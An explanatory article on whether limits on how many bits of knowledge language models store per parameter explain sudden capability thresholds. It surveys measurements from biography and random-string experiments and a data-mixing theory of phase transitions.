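# Can Knowledge Storage Limits Explain Capability Thresholds in Language Models?

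## What is a capability threshold, and what would it mean for storage to explain one?

A capability threshold is a point at which a language model's performance on a task rises steeply, from guessing or complete failure to frequent success. Researchers have reported thresholds for arithmetic, exam questions, the recall of biographical facts and the copying of repeated patterns, but they disagree about the cause. One proposed explanation is limited storage. A model can hold only so much information in its parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, so a behaviour may appear once the model has room for the knowledge that behaviour requires. If so, researchers should be able to work out in advance how large a model must be to perform a given task.

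### Prediction, loss and bits

A language model takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes the main stage of training as repeating this prediction over an enormous body of text. At each position, the training procedure computes a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is zero when that probability is 1 and grows as the probability falls. The procedure then adjusts every parameter slightly to lower the average loss. The model learns facts, such as those about Marie Curie, only because they make some token in the training text easier to predict.

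Taking logarithms to base 2 gives the loss in bits. A choice between two equally likely options takes one bit, so eight options take three bits and the twelve months take log₂ 12, or about 3.6. Suppose the text so far is "Anna Keller was born in the month of". A model that has learned only that all months are equally common gives the right one a probability of 1/12 and has a loss of 3.6 bits. Learning the fact reduces the loss to almost zero, and the reduction is the amount the model has stored about her birth month. The average number of bits, called the entropy, is lower when the options are not equally likely. If half of all people had December birthdays and the other months shared the rest evenly, a birth month would carry about 2.7 bits, because it would be easier to guess.

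Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured knowledge in bits. They generated biographies of invented people and drew each birth date at random from 12 months, 28 days and 200 years. That gives 67,200 possible dates, or about 16 bits per person. Because the dates are random, no general rule helps a model guess them. A model's storage capacity is the largest number of such bits about its training data that it can hold after training. Researchers often report capacity per parameter, and *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) collects estimates ranging from about two to four bits.

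Nearly all large language models are transformers, which pass each token through a stack of 12 to 96 or more blocks (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025). Each block contains attention heads and a feed-forward layer. Attention heads carry information from one position in the text to another. At the end of "Marie Curie was born in the city of", a head can weight "Curie" heavily and "the" lightly, and carry a weighted sum of what the model has computed at those positions to the last position. The feed-forward layer then transforms each position separately.

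Recalling a fact uses both attention and feed-forward layers. *How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) draws on earlier work to describe how they interact. Early attention layers gather the pieces of a name, feed-forward layers act roughly as a lookup table with the name as the key, and late attention layers pick out the attribute that the sentence calls for. A circuit is a set of components that together carry out an operation like this. A model may therefore fail to produce a fact because it has not stored the fact or because it has no working circuit to retrieve it.

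### Emergence

As language models grow, their average loss follows scaling laws, smooth curves that span more than seven orders of magnitude and let developers estimate a large model's loss from the losses of small ones. Individual abilities can be much less predictable. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it, so that extrapolating the smaller models' scores would not have predicted it.

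Wei and colleagues plot accuracy on a set of problems in three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. OpenAI's GPT-3 models score close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training computation, then accuracy climbs sharply at 13 billion parameters. Google's LaMDA models follow the same pattern, but their accuracy climbs at 68 billion. For six emergent tasks, Wei and colleagues also measured the loss on the correct answers, which was already improving in small models whose accuracy was still near chance. They could not use this improvement to predict where accuracy would rise sharply.

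These numbers are now out of date. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, Wei and colleagues found that models of up to roughly 10 billion parameters did no better than guessing, which gives 25 percent on four options. Three years later, *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) reported scores of 40 to 62 percent for four ordinary models with between 1 and 1.7 billion parameters, trained on between 2 and 36 trillion tokens. Wei and colleagues had expected something like this, writing that the scale at which an ability first appears is "not an immutable property of the ability". They cited 14 tasks on which Google's 62-billion-parameter PaLM beat chance while GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, did not.

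So the threshold for an ability depends on how a model is trained, not only on its parameter count. Storage limits could still explain the threshold if the older models left much of their storage unused or filled it with less useful text, but someone would have to show that they did.

### Size, training time and frequency

Researchers report thresholds along three different axes, and much confusion comes from treating them as one.

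The emergence literature treats model size as the main variable, but size rarely varies alone. Wei and colleagues mostly plotted scores against training computation, which depends on both the number of parameters and the amount of text. In most model families the two rise together, so plotting scores against either gives a similar curve. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, isolated size more cleanly. They mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text, held the mixture and the length of training fixed, and trained models of 14 million to 410 million parameters. The smaller models recalled almost none of the biographical facts, but past a certain size, accuracy rose quickly to above 60 percent.

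On the time axis, a single model crosses the threshold during training. Zucchet and colleagues trained a model of 44 million parameters on biographies of this kind and tracked its loss. The model soon learned which universities and birthplaces were common. Its loss then plateaued before the model began to learn which details belonged to which person. The length of the plateau was nearly proportional to the number of people in the data.

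The remaining axis is frequency in the data. The experimenter fixes the model and the length of training, then varies how often a fact occurs or what share of the text comes from one source (the mixing ratio). Gu and colleagues found that a 70-million-parameter model learned almost nothing from the biographies when they made up 25 percent of the text or less. Accuracy began to improve steadily only above 30 percent.

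The number of exposures to a fact (its appearances in training, in whatever wording) does not by itself determine whether a model learns it, so a longer run may not make up for a fact's rarity in the training text. Gu and colleagues kept biographies at 20 percent of the text and trained the 70-million-parameter model sixteen times as long, until each biography had appeared about 3,000 times. Accuracy stayed near zero. But when Allen-Zhu and Li trained models only on biographies, about 1,000 exposures were enough to fill a model's storage.

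The effects of model size and training time can also be mistaken for each other. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) follows models that have the same design and differ only in seed, the random starting point of a training run. These models acquired the same ability at quite different points in training. Larger models acquired it earlier on average, and some small ones never did. A small model that lacks an ability when training stops may have had no room for it, or it may have needed a longer run or a luckier seed. These cases look the same on a plot of final scores against size.

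### Three accounts of a threshold

If storage limits explain capability thresholds, a behaviour appears when a model has enough spare storage for what the behaviour requires. Gu and colleagues compare training to packing a knapsack, where the best use of limited space is to first store whatever lowers the loss most for the space it takes up. Knowledge that is rare or takes up a lot of space is left out until the model has more capacity or storing that knowledge would lower the loss more.

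According to the circuit account, a behaviour appears when the circuit for it forms during training, whether or not the model is short of storage. The circuit may depend on a few attention heads learning to concentrate on exactly the right tokens, and this can happen early or late in a run.

According to the scoring account, which Schaeffer and colleagues put forward in 2023, many thresholds appear because abilities that improve smoothly are scored as all-or-nothing. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* compares this to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The athlete jumps steadily higher with practice, but goes from almost never clearing the hurdle to almost always clearing it within a short period of training.

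Wei and colleagues had suggested two of these ideas in 2022. Answering factual questions without looking anything up might take enough parameters to hold a compressed store of the facts, and exact-match scoring might hide gradual gains. They also suggested that a task requiring a certain number of sequential steps might need a model with about as many layers. Small models would lack capacity in this case too, but the limit would be their number of layers rather than how many bits they can store.

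### Two meanings of "capacity"

In this literature, "capacity" can mean storage capacity, which is measured in bits, or expressive capacity, which is the width, depth and number of attention heads a model needs to carry out a given computation at all. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) uses "minimum capacity" in the expressive sense. Its task is to apply a learned procedure to longer inputs than those seen in training. Successful runs appear abruptly once models have three layers, or two attention heads per layer. One-layer models fail on the longer inputs however wide they are, even though they handle inputs of familiar length perfectly.

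In looped models, reasoning can improve without an increase in storage. A looped model sends its input through the same few layers several times, which adds depth to the computation without adding parameters. *Scaling Latent Reasoning* compares small models with and without loops on invented biographies and finds that they store the same number of bits per parameter. On nested arithmetic with up to 24 operations, answered without writing out any steps, a two-layer model without loops gets 7.5 percent right, while one that runs its two layers six times gets 78 percent. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) reports a similar split in models trained on ordinary text. With a fraction of the parameters, looped models did worse than a full-sized billion-parameter model at answering factual questions from memory, but better at elementary reasoning tasks.

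In the arithmetic test, an ordinary twelve-layer model scored only 34.8 percent on the long expressions. It had enough depth and storage to match the looped model, because in principle its layers could have been six copies of that model's two layers. Training did not produce that solution, and the circuit account is about this kind of failure.

In an ordinary model family, parameter count, width and depth all grow together. A threshold in model size is therefore not evidence of a storage limit unless other evidence rules out a shortage of layers or heads.

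### What would count as an explanation

It is easy to come up with an explanation for a model's success or failure once the result is known. At 175 billion parameters, GPT-3 did no better than chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suspected that its architecture or training objective was the cause, and suggested building a model that reads text in both directions. As Wei and colleagues recount, PaLM later passed the test at 540 billion parameters without any such redesign.

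Under a more demanding standard, an explanation should name a quantity that researchers can measure before the behaviour appears, derive the threshold's location from that quantity, and be open to a result that would count against the explanation. Some recent work on induction, the ability to continue a sequence by copying what followed the same token earlier in the text, comes close. *The Kinetics of Training* (2026) fits a single constant to five models from the openly released Pythia family, holds it fixed, and predicts when six other models will acquire the ability. All six predictions fell within the 25 percent margin registered beforehand, with a median error of 5 percent.

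In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) predicted when induction would emerge in each of 30 small models that differed only in seed, based on when an attention head learned to look at the preceding token. The forecast typically came 975 steps ahead, or about 15 percent of the training run. To check for false alarms, Howe also prepared 33 cases in which missing data or a changed architecture blocked induction. The paper reports that four of the conditions Howe had set in advance for abandoning a claim were met. Both studies concern an ability whose circuit researchers already understood well.

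An equivalent example for storage is a model that must memorize the birth dates of ten million invented people, at 16 bits each. The dates total 160 million bits, so at two bits per parameter the model needs 80 million parameters to store them, not counting the names. If a model half that size recalled nearly every date, the capacity estimate would be wrong. If a thoroughly trained model ten times the required size, with little else to learn, recalled none, a lack of capacity could hardly explain the failure.

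By the same arithmetic, a model with 40 million parameters should recall about half the dates and one with 20 million about a quarter, so recall would rise gradually, with no threshold. A storage limit produces a threshold only if something prevents smaller models from storing any of the dates. The number of bits in the birth dates can be calculated from how the experimenter sampled them, but it is far less clear how many bits a model needs to add three-digit numbers.

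## How many bits of knowledge can a language model store per parameter?

Allen-Zhu and Li estimated that language models can store about two bits of knowledge per parameter, while Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) estimated about 3.6 in *How much do language models memorize?* Both groups trained models on data with a known information content, then used the loss to calculate how much of that information each model had stored. Later experiments have given estimates from half a bit to almost four. This range matters for the storage account because the model size predicted for a threshold at 3.6 bits per parameter is little more than half the size predicted at two bits.

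### Counting the bits in a biography

A program randomly draws a name and six attributes, including birth date, for each person in Allen-Zhu and Li's data.

| Attribute | Possible values | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Birth date | 67,200 | 16.04 |
| Birth city | 200 | 7.64 |
| University | 300 | 8.23 |
| Major | 100 | 6.64 |
| Employer | 263 | 8.04 |
| Gender | 2 | 1.00 |
| Total | | 47.59 |

The program then describes the person in English, picking each sentence from 50 templates and shuffling the order. The text therefore rarely repeats, even when a model is exposed to the same person a thousand times.

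Allen-Zhu and Li start with a counting argument to convert a loss into an amount of storage. If a dataset contains N facts, each with T equally likely values, there are T^N possible datasets. A model with a given setting of its parameters gives only one set of answers, so if training always ended in perfect recall, each dataset would need a different setting. The parameters therefore need at least T^N possible settings, or N log₂ T bits. The argument only works for random data, because with a single fixed dataset, a designer could build the answers into the architecture and the parameters would not have to store anything.

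Allen-Zhu and Li's main theorem extends the argument to real models, which recall facts imperfectly. A model that knows the lists of cities and universities but nothing about a particular person has a total loss of 47.6 bits on the six attributes. If training brings the average loss down to 10 bits, the parameters must hold at least 37.6 bits per person. The loss includes only tokens that state an attribute's value. It excludes phrases such as "received mentorship and guidance from faculty members", which appear in many biographies without distinguishing anyone.

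The bit count needs a separate term for names because the model also has to learn which people exist. The program picks its N names from 160 million possible ones. At the start of a biography, a model that has learned the whole list can at best give every name on it a probability of 1/N, while a model that hasn't learned the list would give each name 1 in 160 million. Learning a name therefore counts as log₂(160,000,000/N) bits.

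Together these terms give what Allen-Zhu and Li call the capacity ratio:

R = N × [(log₂ N₀ − name loss) + (log₂ S₀ − attribute loss)] / P

Here N₀ is the 160 million possible names, S₀ is the number of possible combinations of attributes (about 2 × 10¹⁴), P is the number of parameters, and both losses are in bits. A large model trained on data about few people has a low ratio because the data contains too little information to fill its capacity. Allen-Zhu and Li therefore varied both the number of people and the model size and looked for the highest ratio.

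They trained models with a slightly modified version of OpenAI's GPT-2 design, at sizes from 1 million to 500 million parameters, on biographies of between 10,000 and 10 million people. After 1,000 exposures, the peak ratio was above 2 bits per parameter regardless of the models' depth or width, and no model exceeded 2.3. Whenever the data held no more than 1.8 bits per parameter, the model learned nearly all of it. The peak stayed above 2 when they replaced the biographies with invented ID strings and varied the number of attributes, the length of the strings and the number of possible values. Two newer designs, LLaMA and Mistral, came close to this ratio. So did GPT-2 models with no feed-forward layers, which suggests that attention layers can store facts too.

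Allen-Zhu and Li tested whether models could use the facts they had stored by training them further on questions and answers about half of the people ("What is the birthday of Anya Briar Forger?") and asking the same questions about the other half. The models answered most of these correctly, and only models at the limit of their capacity did noticeably worse than on the original text. When every biography had a single fixed wording, models stored nearly as many bits but could answer almost none of the questions. A storage budget therefore gives the smallest model that could show a behaviour, but a model of that size may still not show it.

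### A budget for ten million people

Suppose a model has to learn the full biographies of ten million people. The program picks their names from 160 million possibilities, or one in sixteen, so each name adds four bits. The other attributes add 47.6 bits, which brings the total to 51.6 bits per person and 516 million bits for everyone. The model needs about 258 million parameters if it stores two bits per parameter, or about 287 million at a more conservative estimate of 1.8.

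Allen-Zhu and Li trained a model of nearly this size on data about ten million people. The model had 20 layers with 16 attention heads each, or about 255 million parameters. The 1,000 exposures took eight and a half days on 64 Nvidia A100 chips.

At two bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits, which "Physics of Language Models: Part 3.3" estimates is more knowledge than English Wikipedia and all English textbooks contain. This comparison is much less certain than the measurement of two bits per parameter, because it relies on a guess that about 20 billion words of text contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge. It also assumes that every fact appears in training often enough for the model to reach two bits per parameter.

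### Exposures and junk data

With only 100 exposures, the peak ratio falls to about one bit per parameter, so storing the ten million biographies would take a model with about 516 million parameters. Designs also start to differ in how much they store. LLaMA and Mistral store 1.3 times less than GPT-2, which Allen-Zhu and Li trace to a type of feed-forward layer that is harder to train. Removing the feed-forward layers from GPT-2 now reduces its capacity by a factor of more than 1.5.

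Short training can also distort estimates of how many parameters a larger set of facts requires. In 2024 Lu and colleagues estimated that a model would need about 1,000 billion parameters to memorize every fact in Wikidata, a public database. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* gives this figure for 100 passes through the data. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) object that Lu's models trained for only 50 to 200 passes, even though recall in the same study kept improving up to about 1,000 passes. With longer training, a much smaller model might be able to memorize Wikidata.

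The other text in the training data affects capacity even more. Allen-Zhu and Li filled seven eighths of the text with junk biographies, drawn from a pool of 100 million other people, and still showed the model each useful biography 100 times. Capacity for the useful facts fell by a factor of 20, to around 0.05 bits per parameter. Longer training recovered most of it. After 300 exposures, capacity was a third of what models trained without junk reached after 100, and after 1,000 exposures it was lower by a factor of only 1.3.

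Details of the experiment suggest that the junk did not do its damage by using up the models' storage. In typical runs each junk person appeared less than once on average, and the models learned almost nothing about them. Junk that repeated the same 1,000 people, which a model can learn, did no harm. When Allen-Zhu and Li put a special token in front of every useful biography, much as a web page might carry the name of its site, the loss shrank from 20-fold to twofold, and with 300 exposures it disappeared. The token added no storage but gave the model a way to tell which text was worth memorizing, so at least part of the original loss occurred because the model failed to learn facts it had room to store. Gu and colleagues later studied the same effect in experiments with biographies and web text.

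### Precision and expert mixtures

Developers often shrink a trained model by rounding its parameters to fewer binary digits. Allen-Zhu and Li trained models with 16-bit numbers and then rounded them. Rounding to 8 bits lost no knowledge, even in models that stored the peak of two bits per parameter. Rounding to 4 bits reduced the peak to 0.7 bits of knowledge per parameter. Four binary digits have room for two bits of knowledge, so the loss comes from the rounding procedure. Allen-Zhu and Li suggested that training models at low precision from the start might avoid it.

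In *Linger and Lose*, Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026) compared low-precision models of 2.5 million to 50 million parameters with otherwise identical models trained at 16 bits, giving each model slightly more biographical data than it could hold. The 8-bit models stored 75 to 98 percent as much as their 16-bit counterparts. The 4-bit models ranged from 89 percent at the smallest size to 32 percent at the largest, and models whose parameters could take only three values ranged from 36 percent to 6 percent.

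The larger models with three-valued parameters at first stored far more knowledge than they had at the end of training, so the maximum of 1.58 bits that such a parameter can hold does not explain the result. With a different learning-rate schedule, the 25-million-parameter model ended with 2.7 times as much knowledge and the 50-million-parameter model with 4.3 times as much.

The collapse also shows a weakness in measuring storage by loss. Paudel and Sheshappanavar traced it to one attribute, birth month, which these models had never learned to predict. As training went on, the models became increasingly confident in their wrong guesses about the month, while their other predictions stayed as good as before. Confident wrong guesses produce a huge loss, and because the capacity ratio adds up the losses on all attributes, the ratio can fall even though the model still remembers the university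 and the employer.

Verbatim recall of ordinary text is similarly sensitive to rounding. In *Bits and Memories* (2026), models with parameters rounded to 8 bits could reproduce passages from their training data almost as well as before. At 4 bits, a model with 410 million parameters lost nearly three quarters of its verbatim recall, and on average it made its first error after about 12 of 32 tokens instead of 28. Its general ability to predict text, by the paper's measure, fell by slightly less than half.

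An estimate of how much knowledge a mixture-of-experts model can store should count all its parameters, with a modest discount. These models replace each feed-forward layer with many small feed-forward networks, called experts, and send each token through only one or two of them. Allen-Zhu and Li tested a model with 32 experts per layer that used 8.8 percent of its parameters on any one token. Counting all its parameters, it stored only 1.3 times less per parameter than an ordinary model after 1,000 exposures to each fact, and 1.5 times less after 100.

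### Memorizing random strings

It is hard to tell memory from skill with ordinary text, because a model may predict a sentence either from having seen it in training or from having learned English. *How much can language models memorize?* (Morris et al., 2026) distinguishes unintended memorization, which is what a model knows about its particular training examples, from generalization, which is what it knows about the process that produces the data. The paper also includes experiments on real text, but its capacity figure comes from experiments on strings of random tokens, which leave nothing to generalize.

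Tan, Du and Feng (2026) repeated the experiment in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* and explained the arithmetic. Each string has 64 tokens, drawn uniformly from a set of 2,048, so each token contains 11 bits and the string contains 704. A standard compression method can use a language model's predictions to encode the string in −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the model gives to the whole string. If a trained model compresses a string to 200 bits, it must have stored the other 504, because the other strings contain no information about this one. Tan and colleagues checked this with 1,024 strings the models had never seen and found savings of less than a quarter of a bit per string.

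The experimenter adds up the savings over all the training strings and repeats the run with more strings. The total rises with the size of the dataset at first, then levels off. The capacity is the total at which it levels off, divided by the number of parameters. One of Tan's runs used a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra parameters that developers train on top of a model while leaving the model's own parameters unchanged. After half of the longest training run, an adapter with 197,000 parameters had stored 620,000 bits from 2,048 strings, the same from 4,096, and 653,000 from 8,192, although the largest dataset contained four times as much information as the smallest.

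Morris and colleagues trained GPT-style models for a million steps each and found that they stored an average of 3.51 bits per parameter with 16-bit numbers (the bfloat16 format) and 3.83 with 32-bit numbers. Doubling the precision therefore increased storage by only about 9 percent. Tan and colleagues got 3.95 bits when they retrained all the parameters of a 2.2-million-parameter model at 32-bit precision. Their adapters stored less, between 2.0 and 3.4 bits per trainable parameter, and adapters on the feed-forward layers stored about one and a half times as much as adapters of equal size on the attention layers. With enough training, a parameter's place in the network can matter more than Allen-Zhu and Li's results suggest.

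Overloading did not always produce a plateau. Tan and colleagues attached an adapter with 550,000 parameters to Qwen2.5, a model already trained on ordinary text. The adapter's measured storage was 93 percent of the information in 1,600 strings, 54 percent for 3,200 strings, and zero for 6,400. A model trained on real text starts out worse than chance on random tokens because it gives higher probability to sequences that resemble real text. The adapter had to undo this bias before the measure could register any stored information. The measure sets partial progress below the chance level to zero, and these runs were short, so the zero does not show that the adapter had learned nothing. The drop to zero may come from this cut-off, as the scoring account would suggest.

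### Why one method gives two bits and the other 3.6

Part of the difference arises because the biography measurement leaves out some of what the model learns. A model trained on biographies also has to learn English templates, the spelling of 300 universities and the fact that a birthplace may come before or after an employer. This takes up parameters but doesn't count towards the two bits. The effect is visible in Allen-Zhu and Li's own data, where the ratio dipped slightly when another language model rewrote the biographies and padded them with irrelevant detail. With random strings, every token counts, and the tokens always come in the same order.

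Training length clearly affects both figures, but it is a less convincing explanation for the gap between them than it first appears. Allen-Zhu and Li's ratio doubled between 100 and 1,000 exposures. Tan's measurement for full retraining rose from 3.04 bits at 16,000 steps to 3.62 at 64,000 and 3.95 at 256,000, with growth slowing to a few percent per doubling. Random-string experiments also tend to run longer, and in one of Tan's, each string appeared about 32,000 times. But Basareh and colleagues allowed up to 40,000 exposures per fact, tuned their training far more thoroughly than earlier studies had, and still measured 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter on their six largest datasets.

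Basareh and colleagues used bare triples such as (Paris, capital_of, France), but with random entities and no English to learn, so the wording of the biographies is a doubtful explanation too. They searched for the smallest model that got every fact right. Morris and colleagues looked for the most information a model could store in total, which it reaches when it has more data than it can hold and knows much of it only in part. Tan's figures for Qwen2.5 show that storage per parameter is lower when recall is nearly complete. The adapter held 1.91 bits per parameter when it had stored 93 percent of its data, and 2.22 when it had stored 54 percent. The difference in required recall cannot explain the whole gap, since Allen-Zhu and Li also gave their models more than they could hold and never saw a ratio above 2.3. Two bits is still the safer figure for predicting when a model will know nearly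 all of some body of facts.

Basareh and colleagues report that storage grows exponentially with a transformer's width, the length of the list of numbers it uses to represent each token, but this result leaves out the embedding table, which holds one such list for every entity and so grows with the data. Without the table, a linear law would seem to greatly underestimate storage. Their largest dataset had 49,920 facts about 16,640 entities, or about 700,000 bits. A model of width 19 memorized it with 4,617 parameters in its single layer and another 316,000 in the table, which is 2.2 bits per parameter overall.

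They also held the number of facts at 9,216 while cutting the number of entities from 9,216 to 96 and adding relations to make up the difference. The table shrank, and the required width rose from 6 to 45. By the same arithmetic, the network stored about 2.2 bits per parameter with 9,216 entities and 1.8 with 96, so it moved storage from the table to its other parameters with only a small loss in bits per parameter.

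### Readings below one bit

Two other recent experiments found much less storage per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used Morris's method on very small transformers with randomly labelled examples, and storage grew by 0.78 bits for each added parameter. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (Nguyen, Norman and Reddy, 2026) found between 0.5 and 1 bit per parameter with random sequences of zeros and ones. In both studies, as in the earlier work, storage grew in proportion to the number of parameters.

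Uneven training data are a likely reason for Nguyen's result. The models trained on 100,000 sequences of 100 bits, and some sequences were far more common than others, like words in ordinary language. Over a full run of the 12-layer models, the most common sequence appeared about four million times and the rarest about 42 times. The loss was still falling slowly when training ended. Real facts are also unevenly repeated, so a model trained on web text may likewise store much less than it could if its data were evenly repeated.

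The same experiments suggest that the number of exposures needed to memorize a fact is not fixed. After 40,000 steps, Nguyen and colleagues replaced all the sequences with new ones. Accuracy fell to chance, then recovered much faster than it had initially risen, although the new sequences had nothing in common with the old ones. The largest one-layer model memorized some of them after a single exposure. Its attention heads had apparently learned to pass on a usable summary of any sequence, so the feed-forward layers only had to store the new associations. Larger models also needed fewer exposures from the start. Allen-Zhu and Li's figure of 1,000 exposures comes from models of at most 500 million parameters trained from scratch, and a large model late in its training may need far fewer.

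### How much could the parameters hold?

All these figures are lower bounds. The loss shows only the minimum information the parameters must contain to predict as well as they do, and they may contain more that the test does not measure. The figures also depend on the training method, and a better one might store more. The only firm limit is the number format. An 8-bit parameter cannot hold more than 8 bits, so Allen-Zhu and Li's rounded models used a quarter of the available space.

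Theory supports the linear law but does not determine its constant. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, a transformer block can store F facts with a number of feed-forward parameters proportional to F log F. F facts with about F possible answers each contain F log₂ F bits, so the parameter count cannot grow more slowly than this if each parameter stores a fixed number of bits. Basareh and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by Kajitsuka and Sato that N facts can fit into roughly √N parameters. However, storing a million one-bit facts in a thousand parameters would require a thousand bits per parameter, and the parameters of real models have only 16 or 32.

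The figure of two bits has a well-known precedent in the perceptron, a simple classifier that adds up weighted inputs and outputs yes or no. Thomas Cover showed in 1965 that a perceptron with n weights can learn random answers to about 2n examples, and Elizabeth Gardner derived the same limit in 1988 with methods from physics. Each answer is one bit, so the limit is two bits per weight. The match with Allen-Zhu and Li's figure may be a coincidence, since the perceptron result does not apply to transformers and Morris's models exceed it.

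The perceptron's limit is also a sharp threshold. A large perceptron can fit almost any set of answers to slightly fewer than 2n examples, but almost no set of answers to slightly more. The threshold is sharp only if every answer must be right. A perceptron that is allowed some mistakes can still fit most of the answers well past 2n, and its error rate rises gradually.

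## How can limited storage make knowledge appear suddenly as models grow?

A model with twice as many parameters can store about twice as many bits, so a storage limit alone should produce gradual improvement. Gu and colleagues show how the limit can still produce a jump when a model trains on a mixture of texts. The facts in one source compete for storage with everything the model could learn from the others, and the share of storage those facts get can change abruptly as the model grows, even though total storage grows smoothly.

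### Facts on their own

Gu's theory describes an ideal learner that can store at most M bits about its training data and uses them in the way that gives the lowest loss on the whole mixture. The theory does not model the training process, so it gives the best result any training method could reach.

Suppose the data consist only of random facts, all equally common. Every stored bit then lowers the loss by the same amount, and it makes no difference which facts the learner stores. Gu and colleagues prove that

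loss = C + p × max(H − M, 0)

where H is the total number of bits in the facts, p is how often each fact comes up, and C is the loss that remains once the learner knows them all. The loss falls in a straight line until there is nothing left to learn.

Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression*, report a result that seems to contradict this. They trained models on biographies like Allen-Zhu and Li's. When every person was equally common, the loss stayed nearly flat as models grew, dropped sharply at a critical size, and then levelled off. They argue that small models learn nobody fully because no person appears more often than the rest, while larger models start to learn some attributes of most people at once.

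The choice of axis could produce much of the same shape. Researchers usually plot loss against the logarithm of model size, which gives every tenfold increase the same width. Under the straight-line law, a model with 1 percent of the required capacity stores 1 percent of the facts and a model with 10 percent stores 10 percent, so 90 percent of the improvement falls within the last tenfold increase. Steady growth therefore looks flat and then steep on such a plot. The axis doesn't explain the jump that Gu and colleagues derive for mixed data, because below the threshold the learner stores none of the facts.

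### Facts mixed with web text

The first things a model stores about English, such as spelling and common phrases, help it predict almost every sentence in web text. Later ones help only with an unusual expression or an obscure subject, so each additional bit lowers the loss by less than the one before. Gu and colleagues describe this with a power law, in which a learner that uses m bits of storage for web text has a web loss of C + A/m^α. Researchers can estimate the constants A and α from the losses of models of different sizes.

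An ideal learner uses each additional bit of storage where it lowers the loss most. A bit used for web text lowers the web loss by about αA/m^(α+1), the slope of the power law. A bit used for a biography lowers the biography loss by the same amount however many biographies are already stored. In a small learner, a bit lowers the loss more when used for web text, so no biographies are stored. As the learner grows, the gain from web text shrinks until it equals the gain from biographies. Beyond that size, every additional bit goes to biographies until all of them are stored, and further bits then go to web text.

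Suppose a model trains on web text and the birth dates of a million invented people. Each date is random and takes 16 bits, so the dates total 16 million bits, which about 8 million parameters could store at two bits per parameter. If the gains from dates and web text become equal at 100 million parameters, a model with 90 million stores none of the dates, although it has more than ten times the capacity they need. A model with 104 million parameters stores half of them, and one with 108 million stores them all. A model trained only on the dates would need just 4 million parameters to store half of them.

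The competing text determines the model size at which learning begins, and the amount of information in the facts determines how much larger the model must be to learn them all. If there were enough dates to fill 200 million parameters, recall would rise gradually as models grew from 100 million to 300 million parameters. Storage limits produce a sharp threshold when the facts are a small part of what the model could hold.

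### Calculating the threshold

Let f be the frequency of a fact in the whole training mixture and r the share of the text that comes from the biographies. Storing one bit of the fact lowers the total loss in proportion to f. Web text makes up the remaining 1 − r of the mixture, so the gains are equal when

(1 − r) × αA / M^(α+1) = f

Solving this equation for M gives the threshold size, at which a model begins to learn facts of that frequency. Solving it for frequency gives the threshold frequency, which is that of the rarest fact a model of size M will learn. When the facts make up a small share of the text, 1 − r is close to 1 and the threshold frequency is proportional to 1/M^(α+1). Capacity in bits is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, so the same exponent applies if M is the number of parameters.

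Gu and colleagues put α at 0.283, which makes the predicted exponent 1.283. A model ten times larger should then learn facts that are about 19 times rarer (10^1.283). They measured an exponent of 1.152, which gives about 14 times rarer. The two results are close for a tenfold increase in size, but the difference compounds as models grow. For a model a hundred times larger, the predicted exponent gives facts that are about 370 times rarer, and the measured exponent gives about 200.

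The equation also predicts mixing ratios. Gu's 70-million-parameter model began to learn the biographies steadily when they made up about 30 percent of the text, or 0.43 parts biography to one part web text. For a model ten times larger and the same set of people, the predicted exponent lowers that ratio by a factor of 19, to about 0.023. The biographies would then need to make up only about 2.2 percent of the text, or 2.9 percent using the measured exponent.

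Pan and colleagues derive the same relationship from a different assumption. They assume that the frequencies of facts follow a power law, much as word frequencies do in natural language, so the k-th most common fact occurs in proportion to 1/k^s. A model with room for K facts stores the K most common ones, so the threshold frequency is proportional to 1/K^s. The facts it leaves out have a combined frequency proportional to 1/K^(s−1), and the avoidable part of the loss shrinks at that rate. The exponent for the threshold frequency is again one more than the exponent for the loss. Pan and colleagues' theory also gives a reason for the power law in web loss that Gu and colleagues assume.

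Pan and colleagues trained models on FineWeb-Edu, a large collection of educational web pages, and compared the loss curves with those from their invented data. They inferred that s lies between 1.35 and 1.5 for knowledge on the web.

| Source of the exponent | Exponent | How much rarer the facts a tenfold larger model learns | How much larger a model must be for facts ten times rarer |
|---|---|---|---|
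| Gu and colleagues, predicted | 1.283 | 19 times | 6.0 times |
| Gu and colleagues, measured | 1.152 | 14 times | 7.4 times |
| Pan and colleagues, inferred for FineWeb-Edu | 1.35 to 1.5 | 22 to 32 times | 4.6 to 5.5 times |

All of these exponents are above 1, so the rarity of the facts a model can store increases faster than the model's size. But the exponents differ enough that a forecast over several orders of magnitude could be off by a large factor. The exponent also does not determine where the first threshold lies. A researcher can find that threshold by experiment or calculate it from A and the number of bits each parameter holds. The number of bits per parameter is uncertain by a factor of nearly two.

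### Testing the theory on biographies

Gu's experiments used Pythia model designs with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. With 70 million parameters, accuracy averaged over three seeds rose from 0.8 percent when biographies made up 25 percent of the text to 58 percent when they made up 45 percent. A model with 410 million parameters was still near zero when biographies made up 30 percent of the text, but reached about 80 percent accuracy at 40 percent. The larger model had more people to learn about, so each person's biography was rarer for a given share of biographies in the text.

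An ideal learner would score exactly zero on the biographies up to the threshold. The trained models' scores stayed close to zero over that range and then rose steeply.

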